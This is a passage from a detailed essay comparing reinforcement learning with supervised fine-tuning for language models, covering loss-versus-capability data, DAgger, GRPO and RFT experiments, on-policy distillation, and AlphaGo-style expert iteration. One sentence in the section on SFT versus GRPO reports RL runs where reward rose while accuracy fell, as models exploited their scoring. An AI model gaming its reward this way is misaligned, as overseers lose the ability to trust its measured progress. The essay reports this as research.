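The experiments so far used small models, and the largest RL runs take place inside companies that publish few details. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a rare comparison for frontier models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki's proposal to use pretraining loss as a basis for shared limits on development. Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so it can't measure what RL contributes.

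He compared pretraining loss with scores on a capability index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic uses its own version internally. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these figures from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
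| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

These figures are strong evidence against using pretraining loss alone to judge how capable a finished model is. They are also consistent with the elicitation view, under which models with similar bases can differ greatly depending on how much of their ability later training has brought out. Pachocki himself notes, as a drawback of his measure, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

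The table also shows that pretraining matters. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points more than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. The difference in loss is small in absolute terms, with GPT-4.5 typically giving the correct next token a probability only about one percentage point higher. However, some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and nobody knows what the minimum is. If the minimum on this text were 0.7, GPT-4.5 would have removed about 14% of GPT-4o's avoidable loss. Small differences in loss may therefore reflect large differences in ability, especially as models approach the minimum.

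A reasoning model built on a base with GPT-4.5's loss would be the most informative addition to the table. If o3's post-training added far more than 22 points to this better base, that would suggest RL brings out ability gained in pretraining. If it added the same 22 points, pretraining and RL would look more independent.

### What else changed between the models

The rise from 127 to 149 measures everything that changed after pretraining, and RL was only part of that. The o-series models write long reasoning before they answer, so they use much more computing power per question than GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the first of the three Claude models that could reason at length, and most of the improvement across the three came with that model. RL teaches a model to use long reasoning well, but giving any model more time would probably produce some of the gain. Karan and Du's result,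 which took nearly nine times the tokens and no training, shows how large that part can be.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* faces the same difficulty for the industry as a whole. Within a few months, developers began to use more computing power for each answer, more RL in post-training, and models that write out their reasoning. Progress sped up at about that time on most of the measures in the analysis. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast. The timing is consistent with a large effect from RL, but the other two changes could explain it equally well.

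In Epoch AI's analysis, the one exception to the speed-up in progress was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on this kind of setting. If that is right, some of the gains from RL are specific to the kinds of work that models practised, since RL that brought out a general ability should have helped on these tasks too.

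Post-training can also include supervised stages, as it did for DeepSeek's R1. If OpenAI used such stages for o1 and o3, supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of their gain. Post-training is also hard to separate from pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the distinction between phases of training.

Finally, OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and a base model could learn a great deal about medicine or history without its loss on that code falling much. According to thezvi, some readers worry that OpenAI's figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal about 0.859 per old one, and GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 would be much larger than reported. The comparison between GPT-4o and the o-series should not be affected, since those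 models came after the change.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The newsletter thezvi concludes that the company's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the exception of the larger GPT-4.5. If the loss figures are reliable, this period is the best evidence from frontier models that a developer can make very large gains without a much better base model.

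That period ended in 2026. The AI evaluation organisation METR analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

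Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. thezvi, who reports this concern, thinks an artefact is unlikely but possible because the held-out text is small. Pachocki attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to earlier investments in research and computing power, and less to AI doing some of the research.

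If the fall is real, the effects of pretraining and RL become harder to separate. From 2023 to 2025, base models barely changed while post-training improved, so most of the gains had to come from post-training. In 2026, both have been changing. The recent advances in mathematics could come from better base models, more RL or the combination, since a better base model succeeds more often and so gives RL more to learn from.

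A comparison between companies could help. Microsoft measured a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out code, using the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes this as close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the finished models built on these two bases differ widely in ability even with the same computing power per answer, most of the difference probably arose after pretraining. Attributing it to RL would also require the companies to publish how much of their post-training was RL and how much was supervised.

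## What a model gains by training on its own outputs

RL differs from fine-tuning on human solutions in two ways. The model generates its own training text, and a score determines which outputs become more likely. Comparing finished models such as GPT-4o and o3 can't separate the effects of these two differences. Smaller experiments can, because a developer can train a model on its own outputs without a reward, or keep the reward and stop collecting new outputs.

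Supervised learning can share the first advantage. A developer can collect a model's own attempts and ask an expert, or a better model, what should have come next. If most of RL's benefit comes from training the model on its own outputs, the case that RL is necessary is weaker.

### How one mistake leads to more

Distribution shift can make an imitator's mistakes compound. For example, a program that learns to steer from recordings of good driving has few examples of a car near the edge of the road. If it drifts there, it is more likely to steer badly again.

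Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the imitator errs at an average rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. Its total cost $J(\pi)$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 10, which is like getting 10 of the 100 steps wrong.

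A worst case that reaches this figure is easy to construct, even with such a small error rate. An average of 0.1% over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and no chance of one later on the expert's path. If that first mistake leaves the imitator lost for the whole task, it gets all 100 steps wrong one time in ten, or 10 steps wrong on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a less extreme example, in which each output builds on the one before. If an error persists until a second error cancels it, their formula gives about 4.7 wrong outputs in 100.

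Now suppose the imitator has the same error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself. The bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover at once, $u$ is about 1 and the extra cost is at most 0.1 instead of 10. When a mistake is irreversible, as when the car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

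Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to get this second kind of guarantee. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains on these labels together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't waste time in situations that a better one would never reach. They found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

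DAgger uses only supervised updates, with no reward. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to train on a model's own attempts, whether or not that training uses RL.

The main expense is the expert's time. For the meeting-room exercise, a programmer would have to read each of the model's half-written programs and write the best next line, even for those that had already gone wrong in line three. A test suite gives less information, since it shows only whether the finished program passes, but it can check a million programs automatically.

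### When plain imitation is enough

The first bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how many demonstrations an imitator needs. With $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps and a reward of up to 1 per step, the older analysis limits the shortfall to about $H^2\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. Foster and colleagues proved that plain imitation can achieve about

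$$\frac{H\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

With 100 steps, this means roughly 100 times fewer demonstrations for the same result. If the reward is a single score between 0 and 1 for the whole attempt, the bound doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Their proof considers whole attempts instead of single steps. Suppose only 0.1% of the imitator's attempts contain any departure from the expert. Even if it loses all 100 points in each of those, its average loss is 0.1 points per attempt.

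The result requires the logarithmic loss, which is used in pretraining and SFT. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step and be able to represent the expert's policy, and the expert must always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues showed that under these conditions, consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement.

Language models meet the first two conditions, but often not the others. A small model may be unable to represent a larger one. A model also can't copy a programmer who looked something up in a document the model never saw. And people don't all write the same next line. Foster and colleagues proved that when experts act partly at random, the penalty can grow with $H^2$ after all, unless mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

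In experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, models that imitated RL-trained experts did not fall further behind those experts as the task got longer. Transformers generating text mostly showed the same pattern, though less clearly. So compounding errors are a real danger for imitators, but a large model with good demonstrations may largely avoid them.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises a different doubt about applying the argument to language models. The usual reason to learn from one's own attempts is that the learner finds out how to recover from mistakes, but a language model can only add tokens, so it can't delete a wrong line. However, a reasoning model can write that the line was wrong and start again, and a coding agent can edit the file. Recovery should therefore matter more for long reasoning and agentic work than for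 short answers.

### The same prompts and verifier

The theory doesn't determine the size of the effect, so measuring it requires an experiment. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) using the same problems and verifier, and registered the hypotheses and predictions in September 2026, before the first training run.

Each problem starts with a range of whole numbers and applies several operations to produce one number as the answer. For example, one hard problem takes the numbers from 3 to 51, keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and takes the median, which is 652. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. In the main comparison, both methods trained the model on 73 problems that it had solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

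The setup favored RFT because Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for it on each set of problems, but ran GRPO with a single recipe based on earlier work. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs for each trained model.

| Model | Correct when it always picks the likeliest token | Correct on a typical sampled attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
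| RFT, one round | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

On the main measure, in the first column, GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher than one-round RFT, which didn't improve on the base model even with its best settings. The base model and the GRPO model scored almost the same in the last column, which was measured on 100 of the 300 test problems. GRPO made the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, as in the pass@k experiments by Yue and colleagues.

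GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail, so it automatically concentrates on problems of middling difficulty. Chaudhry expected this to explain most of the gap between GRPO and RFT. If so, choosing such problems for RFT in advance should have closed most of the gap, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the selected problems than with the full set of 100. Since testing the same model on a different computer could change its score by up to 2.3 points, Chaudhry concluded only that the selection did not help.

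RFT recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points when it sampled again from the latest model in each of three rounds. This gain is not much larger than the differences between computers. The three-round version also trained on more samples for more steps, and Chaudhry added it after seeing the first test results.

### Possible causes of the remaining gap

The other 7.7 points could have several causes, which the experiment did not separate. GRPO updated its sampling policy 300 times, compared with three times for repeated RFT. It also learned from failed attempts and used a learning rate five times as high. On the selected problems, it drew 19,200 samples, compared with 14,016 for repeated RFT. The extra samples probably explain little, because GRPO still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets where both methods drew the same number.

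RFT also trained on relatively few solutions to hard problems, whereas GRPO sampled eight attempts each time a problem came up, regardless of difficulty. About three quarters of GRPO's improvement over the base model came from hard problems, where its score rose from 29.0% to 52.7%. Chaudhry therefore suggests that limiting the number of answers RFT keeps per problem might narrow the gap without changing the loss function.

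Learning from failures may matter less than it seems. Chaudhry cites Xiong and colleagues (2025), whose method trains only on successful attempts but draws new ones at every step, and performed about as well as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that only penalising failures often matched GRPO too. If training on either successes or failures alone is nearly enough when the samples are fresh, the gap is more likely to come from frequent resampling than from learning from failures. The comparison is loose, though, because Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems and Chaudhry used at most 100.

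The results also depend on a limit of 4,352 tokens per answer. Models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers and hit the limit more often. This didn't change the ranking on the main test, where GRPO would still lead by 7.8 points if every unfinished RFT answer counted as right and every unfinished GRPO answer as wrong. On a harder set with longer problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers, so Chaudhry drew no conclusion from that set. All the results come from one artificial task and one small model, and training adjusted only a small set of weights added to that model.

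### How fresh the outputs need to be

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of fresh samples more directly. Its method was meant to shorten the reasoning of two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The method samples eight responses to each question, keeps the correct ones of at most 3,500 tokens, takes an ordinary SFT step on those, and samples again from the updated model.

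On average across five sets of mathematics problems, the smaller model's responses shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The larger model's responses shrank by about 70%, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. On accuracy and length combined, the method did better than five RL methods designed for the same purpose.

They then ran a version that collected the data for 50 training steps at once. The filter, loss and number of questions were the same, and the model still generated a new dataset seven times during training. This version shortened the larger model's responses only modestly and made it much less accurate. When they made the model sample more cautiously than it normally would, so that its outputs no longer followed its real probabilities, its responses became too short and its accuracy also fell.

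These results support refreshing the data often, but only for a task that mostly required choosing among abilities the models already had. They don't show how often a model needs fresh data when learning something harder. Microsoft AI trained on attempts up to 40 steps old, so the acceptable age of the data evidently varies.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues call their method reward-free, but its filter is equivalent to a reward of 1 for a correct, short response and 0 for any other. Their experiment therefore shows how much fresh outputs add to a scoring signal, but not how much they help without one.

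### A teacher in place of a reward

On-policy distillation removes the reward. As in DAgger, the learner makes the attempt and an expert judges each step, but here the expert is another model. The loss adds up the differences between the two models' probabilities at each token of an answer $y$ that the student wrote:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

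In the meeting-room exercise, the careless program uses "less than or equal to" in one comparison where it should use "less than". Suppose the student gives the correct symbol a probability of 30% at that point and the teacher gives it 95%. That token adds about 1.5 to the loss, while tokens on which the two models agree add almost nothing. The student learns where its mistake is and what to write instead. With GRPO, it would have received only a 0 for the whole program.

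This detail greatly reduces the computation needed for training. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *On-Policy Distillation* that it repeated a result from Alibaba's Qwen3, matching the reasoning scores of RL with a fraction of the computation. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the Qwen3 report found that the method gave better results than RL in about a tenth of the computing time. Developers also train larger models this way. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, learned from more than ten specialised teachers.

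How well on-policy distillation works depends on the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the student and teacher need compatible thinking patterns, and that even a higher-scoring teacher must offer something the student hasn't already seen in training. The savings also exclude the resources used to produce the teacher, which usually learned its skill through RL. But when training the student, the teacher's evaluation of the student's own attempts can replace the reward entirely. The success of on-policy distillation is therefore good evidence that much of the benefit of RL comes from correcting a model in the situations it reaches.

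### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. Training on the model's own outputs should reduce this damage, because the model can learn to solve a new task with a smaller change to its policy.

Suppose a model passes the meeting-room tests in 25% of its attempts, and a developer wants to train it to pass every time. Of the many policies that would do this, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model writes the model's own correct programs in their original proportions. Its divergence is $-\log 0.25$, or about 1.4. If the developer instead trains the model to always write one programmer's solution, to which it originally gave a probability of one in a million, the divergence is $\log 10^6$, or about 13.8, for the same test score.

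*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), named for this preference for nearby solutions, links forgetting to how far a model has moved from its starting point. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also credits on-policy data with reducing forgetting. The arithmetic applies to RFT as much as to RL, since in one round of RFT the model is trained toward exactly the nearest policy. If this explanation is right, the protection against forgetting comes from training on the model's own outputs, not from the policy gradient.

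*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares how much RL and SFT change a model. The team took reasoning written by RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared each version's probabilities with the base model's at every token. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% after a more cautious form of RL. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

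Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices as the base model wrote gradually recovered the whole improvement from RL. Putting a similar number of the base model's choices into the RL model's answers lowered scores to the base model's level.

This fits the idea that RL adjusts a few decisions and leaves the rest alone. But it is indirect evidence about forgetting, because the team tested mainly competition mathematics, with some science questions. A model could change little in how it reasons about mathematics and more in how it does other tasks, such as writing a letter.

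### Whether supervised fine-tuning only memorises

A related claim, from the 2025 paper "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" by Chu and colleagues, is that RL teaches skills that carry over to new problems, whereas SFT teaches a model to repeat its training data. Two later studies found that the result depends on what the SFT data contain.

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) trained four models that can read images, using the same source of problems for both methods. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks that include images.

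| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

SFT did better on the three weaker models, and GRPO did better on the strongest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the weaker models succeed. SFT with 2,000 examples did about as well as RL with 20,000. After training on problems with images, SFT also carried over better than GRPO to text-only problems, contrary to the slogan.

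In some of the RL runs, the reward also kept rising while accuracy on the benchmarks fell, which can't happen with SFT. So the models were learning to do well on the training problems, or to exploit how they were scored, without getting better at mathematics.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair to RL. The SFT examples contained full reasoning written by Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, whereas RL used only scores. A weaker model could learn from SFT how a stronger one reasons, but that advantage comes from having a teacher, not from the loss function.

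Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether earlier comparisons had given SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tests. RL used eight attempts at each problem, while the usual SFT dataset has one solution per problem.

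With one solution per problem, SFT matched RL in mathematics but fell behind on the other tests. It came close when Hou and colleagues used as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. When they also added the roughly 98,000 incorrect attempts, SFT did about as well as RL on both mathematics and the other tests. Many of the incorrect attempts contain correct steps before the mistake, which may explain the surprising benefit of training a model to imitate them.

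Larger datasets also contain rarer methods of solving problems. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods in the solutions and found 138 methods, most of them uncommon. As the dataset grew, the trained model used the uncommon methods more often and solved more problems with them. This helps explain why training on a narrow set of examples can look like memorisation, and it gives developers a reason to keep many different solutions.

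Training on solutions by the RL-trained version of the same model also led to better results on the other tests than training on solutions by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The best large dataset took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained version and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and training on it beat RL. So SFT can generalise as well as RL or better, but in this experiment an RL-trained model wrote most of the examples, and they worked partly because they resembled what the model being trained would have written.

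Scores on the other tests are also easy to misread. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2%, no better than guessing. RL raised this to 45.7%, although the training problems were all mathematical. Most of that gain probably came from giving answers in a format that could be scored, since a model with 7 billion parameters would learn little about the test's other subjects from competition math problems.

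### Why checking can be easier to learn than producing

Swamy and colleagues examine why online methods of training on human preferences usually work better than offline methods. Both start with pairs of answers, labeled to show which one a person preferred. Offline methods train the policy directly on these pairs. Online methods first train a reward model on the pairs, then use it for RL on the policy's own outputs. The advantage of online methods is puzzling because neither the reward model nor the policy's outputs add any information about what people prefer beyond what is already in the pairs.

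Swamy and colleagues proved that the two approaches should end at the same policy if training finds the optimum and the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. The results differ in practice, so at least one of these assumptions must fail. They argue that for many tasks a good checker is simpler than a good producer, so a learner can find the checker from less data.

In Sudoku, the rule for a valid grid fits in one sentence, but a method for solving hard puzzles takes several pages. Someone who sees a few valid and invalid grids can work out the rule, then practise on new puzzles and check the results without help.

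A rough calculation shows how many comparisons this can save. Each comparison between two answers provides at most one bit of information, so picking the right checker out of 1,000 simple ones takes at least about 10 comparisons, while picking the right policy out of $10^{30}$ takes at least about 100. With 20 comparisons, a learner could identify the checker but not the policy. Once it has the checker, it can use computing power instead of more comparisons to search for a policy that scores well. In effect, it only has to consider policies that are best according to one of the 1,000 checkers.

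Swamy and colleagues tested this and several rival explanations on models that learned to summarise text. They found evidence against the ideas that RL does better only because it stays closer to the starting model and that on-policy samples simply make optimisation easier. They describe their own explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, and accept that the others may contribute.

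If this explanation is right, RL should have less of an advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing one, such as planning ten years of research. Its advantage should be large for programming, where developers can use a test suite instead of training a model to check answers. A test suite can also check programs that nobody has written before, so it adds information that the existing examples may lack.

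### The same outputs with different rewards

A model that trains equally on all its own outputs learns nothing on average, so the outputs become useful only when something distinguishes the good ones. Chaudhry ran two further tests that show how much this distinction matters. Both used the GRPO settings on the full set of 100 problems and changed only the reward, so the model still trained on its own fresh outputs each time.

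| Reward | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 78.7% |
| 1 for stating any final answer clearly | 63.7% |
| 1 or 0 at random | 47.7% |
| No training | 67.3% |

A random reward made the model much worse than no training. Rewarding a clear final answer also lowered the main score, but it raised accuracy on a typical sampled attempt from 42.5% to 60.3%. Neither version of RFT raised it that much, so RFT's gain on that measure could also have come from clearer formatting. Each of these rewards had only one run, but the 31-point gap between the correct and random rewards is far larger than chance or a change of computer would explain.

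In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems whose solutions contained deliberate errors, then applied GRPO with a correct reward. After fine-tuning alone, the model solved 43.6% of problems within two attempts if it had trained on correct examples, and 13.8% if every example was wrong. After GRPO, it solved about 60% in both cases.

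GRPO without any SFT reached 35%. When the model first trained on eight short examples with the right layout but wrong arithmetic, GRPO brought it to 69.3%. The examples taught the model how to lay out an answer, so the correct arithmetic had to come from pretraining and the reward. For a small model and simple problems, a correct reward on the model's own attempts mattered far more than whether the examples were correct.

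Outputs and reward work together, so RL's advantage can't be divided into a fixed percentage for each. In Chaudhry's main comparison, refreshing the outputs accounts for at least a few of the 10.9 points, and probably more, because three rounds are far fewer than GRPO's 300. Zhao, Chen and colleagues found that most of the gain on their task depended on frequent refreshing. These results suggest that when a model can already sometimes solve a problem, a large part of RL's advantage over SFT comes from training on the model's own current outputs.

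In RL, the reward shows which outputs are good. A teacher or an expert can also do this, often in more detail, and then supervised learning on the model's own attempts can match RL at a lower cost. This stops working when nobody can say what the model should have written but a program can check whether the result is correct.

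## Where labels better than human work come from

People who think RL is necessary point out that nobody can write examples of work beyond human ability. In *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, Varoquaux (2025) similarly argues that a system trained to imitate people can hardly surpass them, whereas RL can find strategies that nobody has thought of.

The argument assumes that each target comes from one person. Targets can also come from a program or from the combined work of many people. If these targets are better than anything one person would produce, a model could surpass people by supervised learning alone. Whether RL is then unnecessary depends on what made the targets better.

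### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first superhuman Go program, started from human games. One network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through the policy gradient. Another learned to predict a game's winner from a position, and a search program used both networks to look ahead. A version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

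AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used no human games and started by playing random moves against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a player of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. The human-trained player predicted professionals' moves more accurately and at first played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

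A network can therefore predict human moves better than another network and still play worse. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then shifted to variations that professionals had not known. A network trained to predict professionals' moves would score worse for choosing those variations.

However, human games aren't a handicap if training continues beyond them. AlphaGo Master used human data and much the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

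### Learning from a search

AlphaGo Zero's network is trained by supervised learning, not by the policy gradient. It learns to copy a stronger player, which is the same network with time to look ahead.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this method expert iteration. They developed it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. The "expert" is a slow search program and the "apprentice" is a fast neural network. They repeat four steps:

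1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches ahead from each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
3. The apprentice trains by supervised learning to predict these records.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

The expert uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, spends more simulations on moves that have gone well so far, and plays the move it has explored most.

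At the start there is no trained network to guide the search, so it evaluates a position by playing random moves until someone wins. Anthony and colleagues used such a search, running 10,000 simulations per move, to label about 400,000 positions, and trained an apprentice network on them. Without doing any search, the apprentice played about as well as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games. When the apprentice then guided the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the original. Doubling the original's simulations would have raised its win rate against itself only from 50% to 56%.

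AlphaGo Zero repeats this cycle on a much larger scale. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. To choose each move in a self-play game, the search runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation favours moves that have led to good results so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position.

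The share of simulations that start with move $a$ becomes the target $\pi_a$. After the game, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations on it. The target is then 75%, and training raises the network's probability toward it. The second term is the SFT loss from the first section, except that the search provides a target probability for every move instead of a single right answer.

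A network with random weights can't judge positions, so its first searches are of little use. But the rules score every finished game, and positions near the end are the easiest to learn to judge. Later searches can use these judgments to find better moves a little earlier in the game, and the improvement gradually spreads back toward the opening. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of starting from random play.

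Both sides of the debate about RL can claim this result. People who think RL is unnecessary can point out that every update to the network was a supervised step toward a known target. In Hex, this worked better than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. One likely reason is that search gives a target for every move, while REINFORCE learns only from the result of the whole game.

People who think RL is necessary can reply that the targets came from the program's own trial and error, scored by who won. Both the Hex and the Go researchers call their methods RL. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as a version of approximate policy iteration, a family of RL methods that repeatedly evaluate a policy and improve it. The method also has all three features in Byrnes's definition, since the program explores, gets scores, and isn't told the best move.

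Both descriptions are accurate. The first apprentice in Hex is the more useful example for someone who wants to avoid RL, because its labels came from exact rules and a large amount of computing, without a trained policy. That apprentice only matched its teacher, though, and the large gain came from searching again with the new network.

Even after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had learned only part of the skill of its search. The program's Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network rated slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

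### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) tested how much of a search program's skill a network can acquire through supervised learning. Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. A single copy of Stockfish would need about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion labels. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these estimates. To play, it rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without searching through the opponent's replies.

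In fast games against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The transformer also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. The positions it trained on came from games between people, but their skill didn't limit its strength because all the labels came from Stockfish.

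But the transformer was still much weaker than Stockfish, its teacher. Against other programs on Lichess, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2713 with the thinking time it had used for the labels. With a rating gap of 414, the transformer would on average score about 8 points in 100 games against Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, increasing the model from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised its rating by 234, but then doubling its size raised it by only 40. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach.

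*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. That algorithm is Stockfish, so whether RL contributed to the transformer's skill depends on how Stockfish got so good. Stockfish combines search with a small network that evaluates positions. Ruoss and colleagues say this network learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which judged positions by human rules of thumb. By their account, human knowledge and search produced the labels without any RL.

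However, Stockfish's developers also acknowledge training its networks on data from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by self-play in the same way as AlphaZero. RL therefore probably contributed to the labels, so the experiment isn't a clean example of superhuman labels made without it.

A cleaner version is possible, because chess programs surpassed people long before they used RL of this kind. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, using search and an evaluation designed by people. A developer could train a network on positions labeled by a program like that. But if the network again ended up hundreds of points below the program, the program would have to be far above the best people for the network to surpass them.

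### Averaging out mistakes

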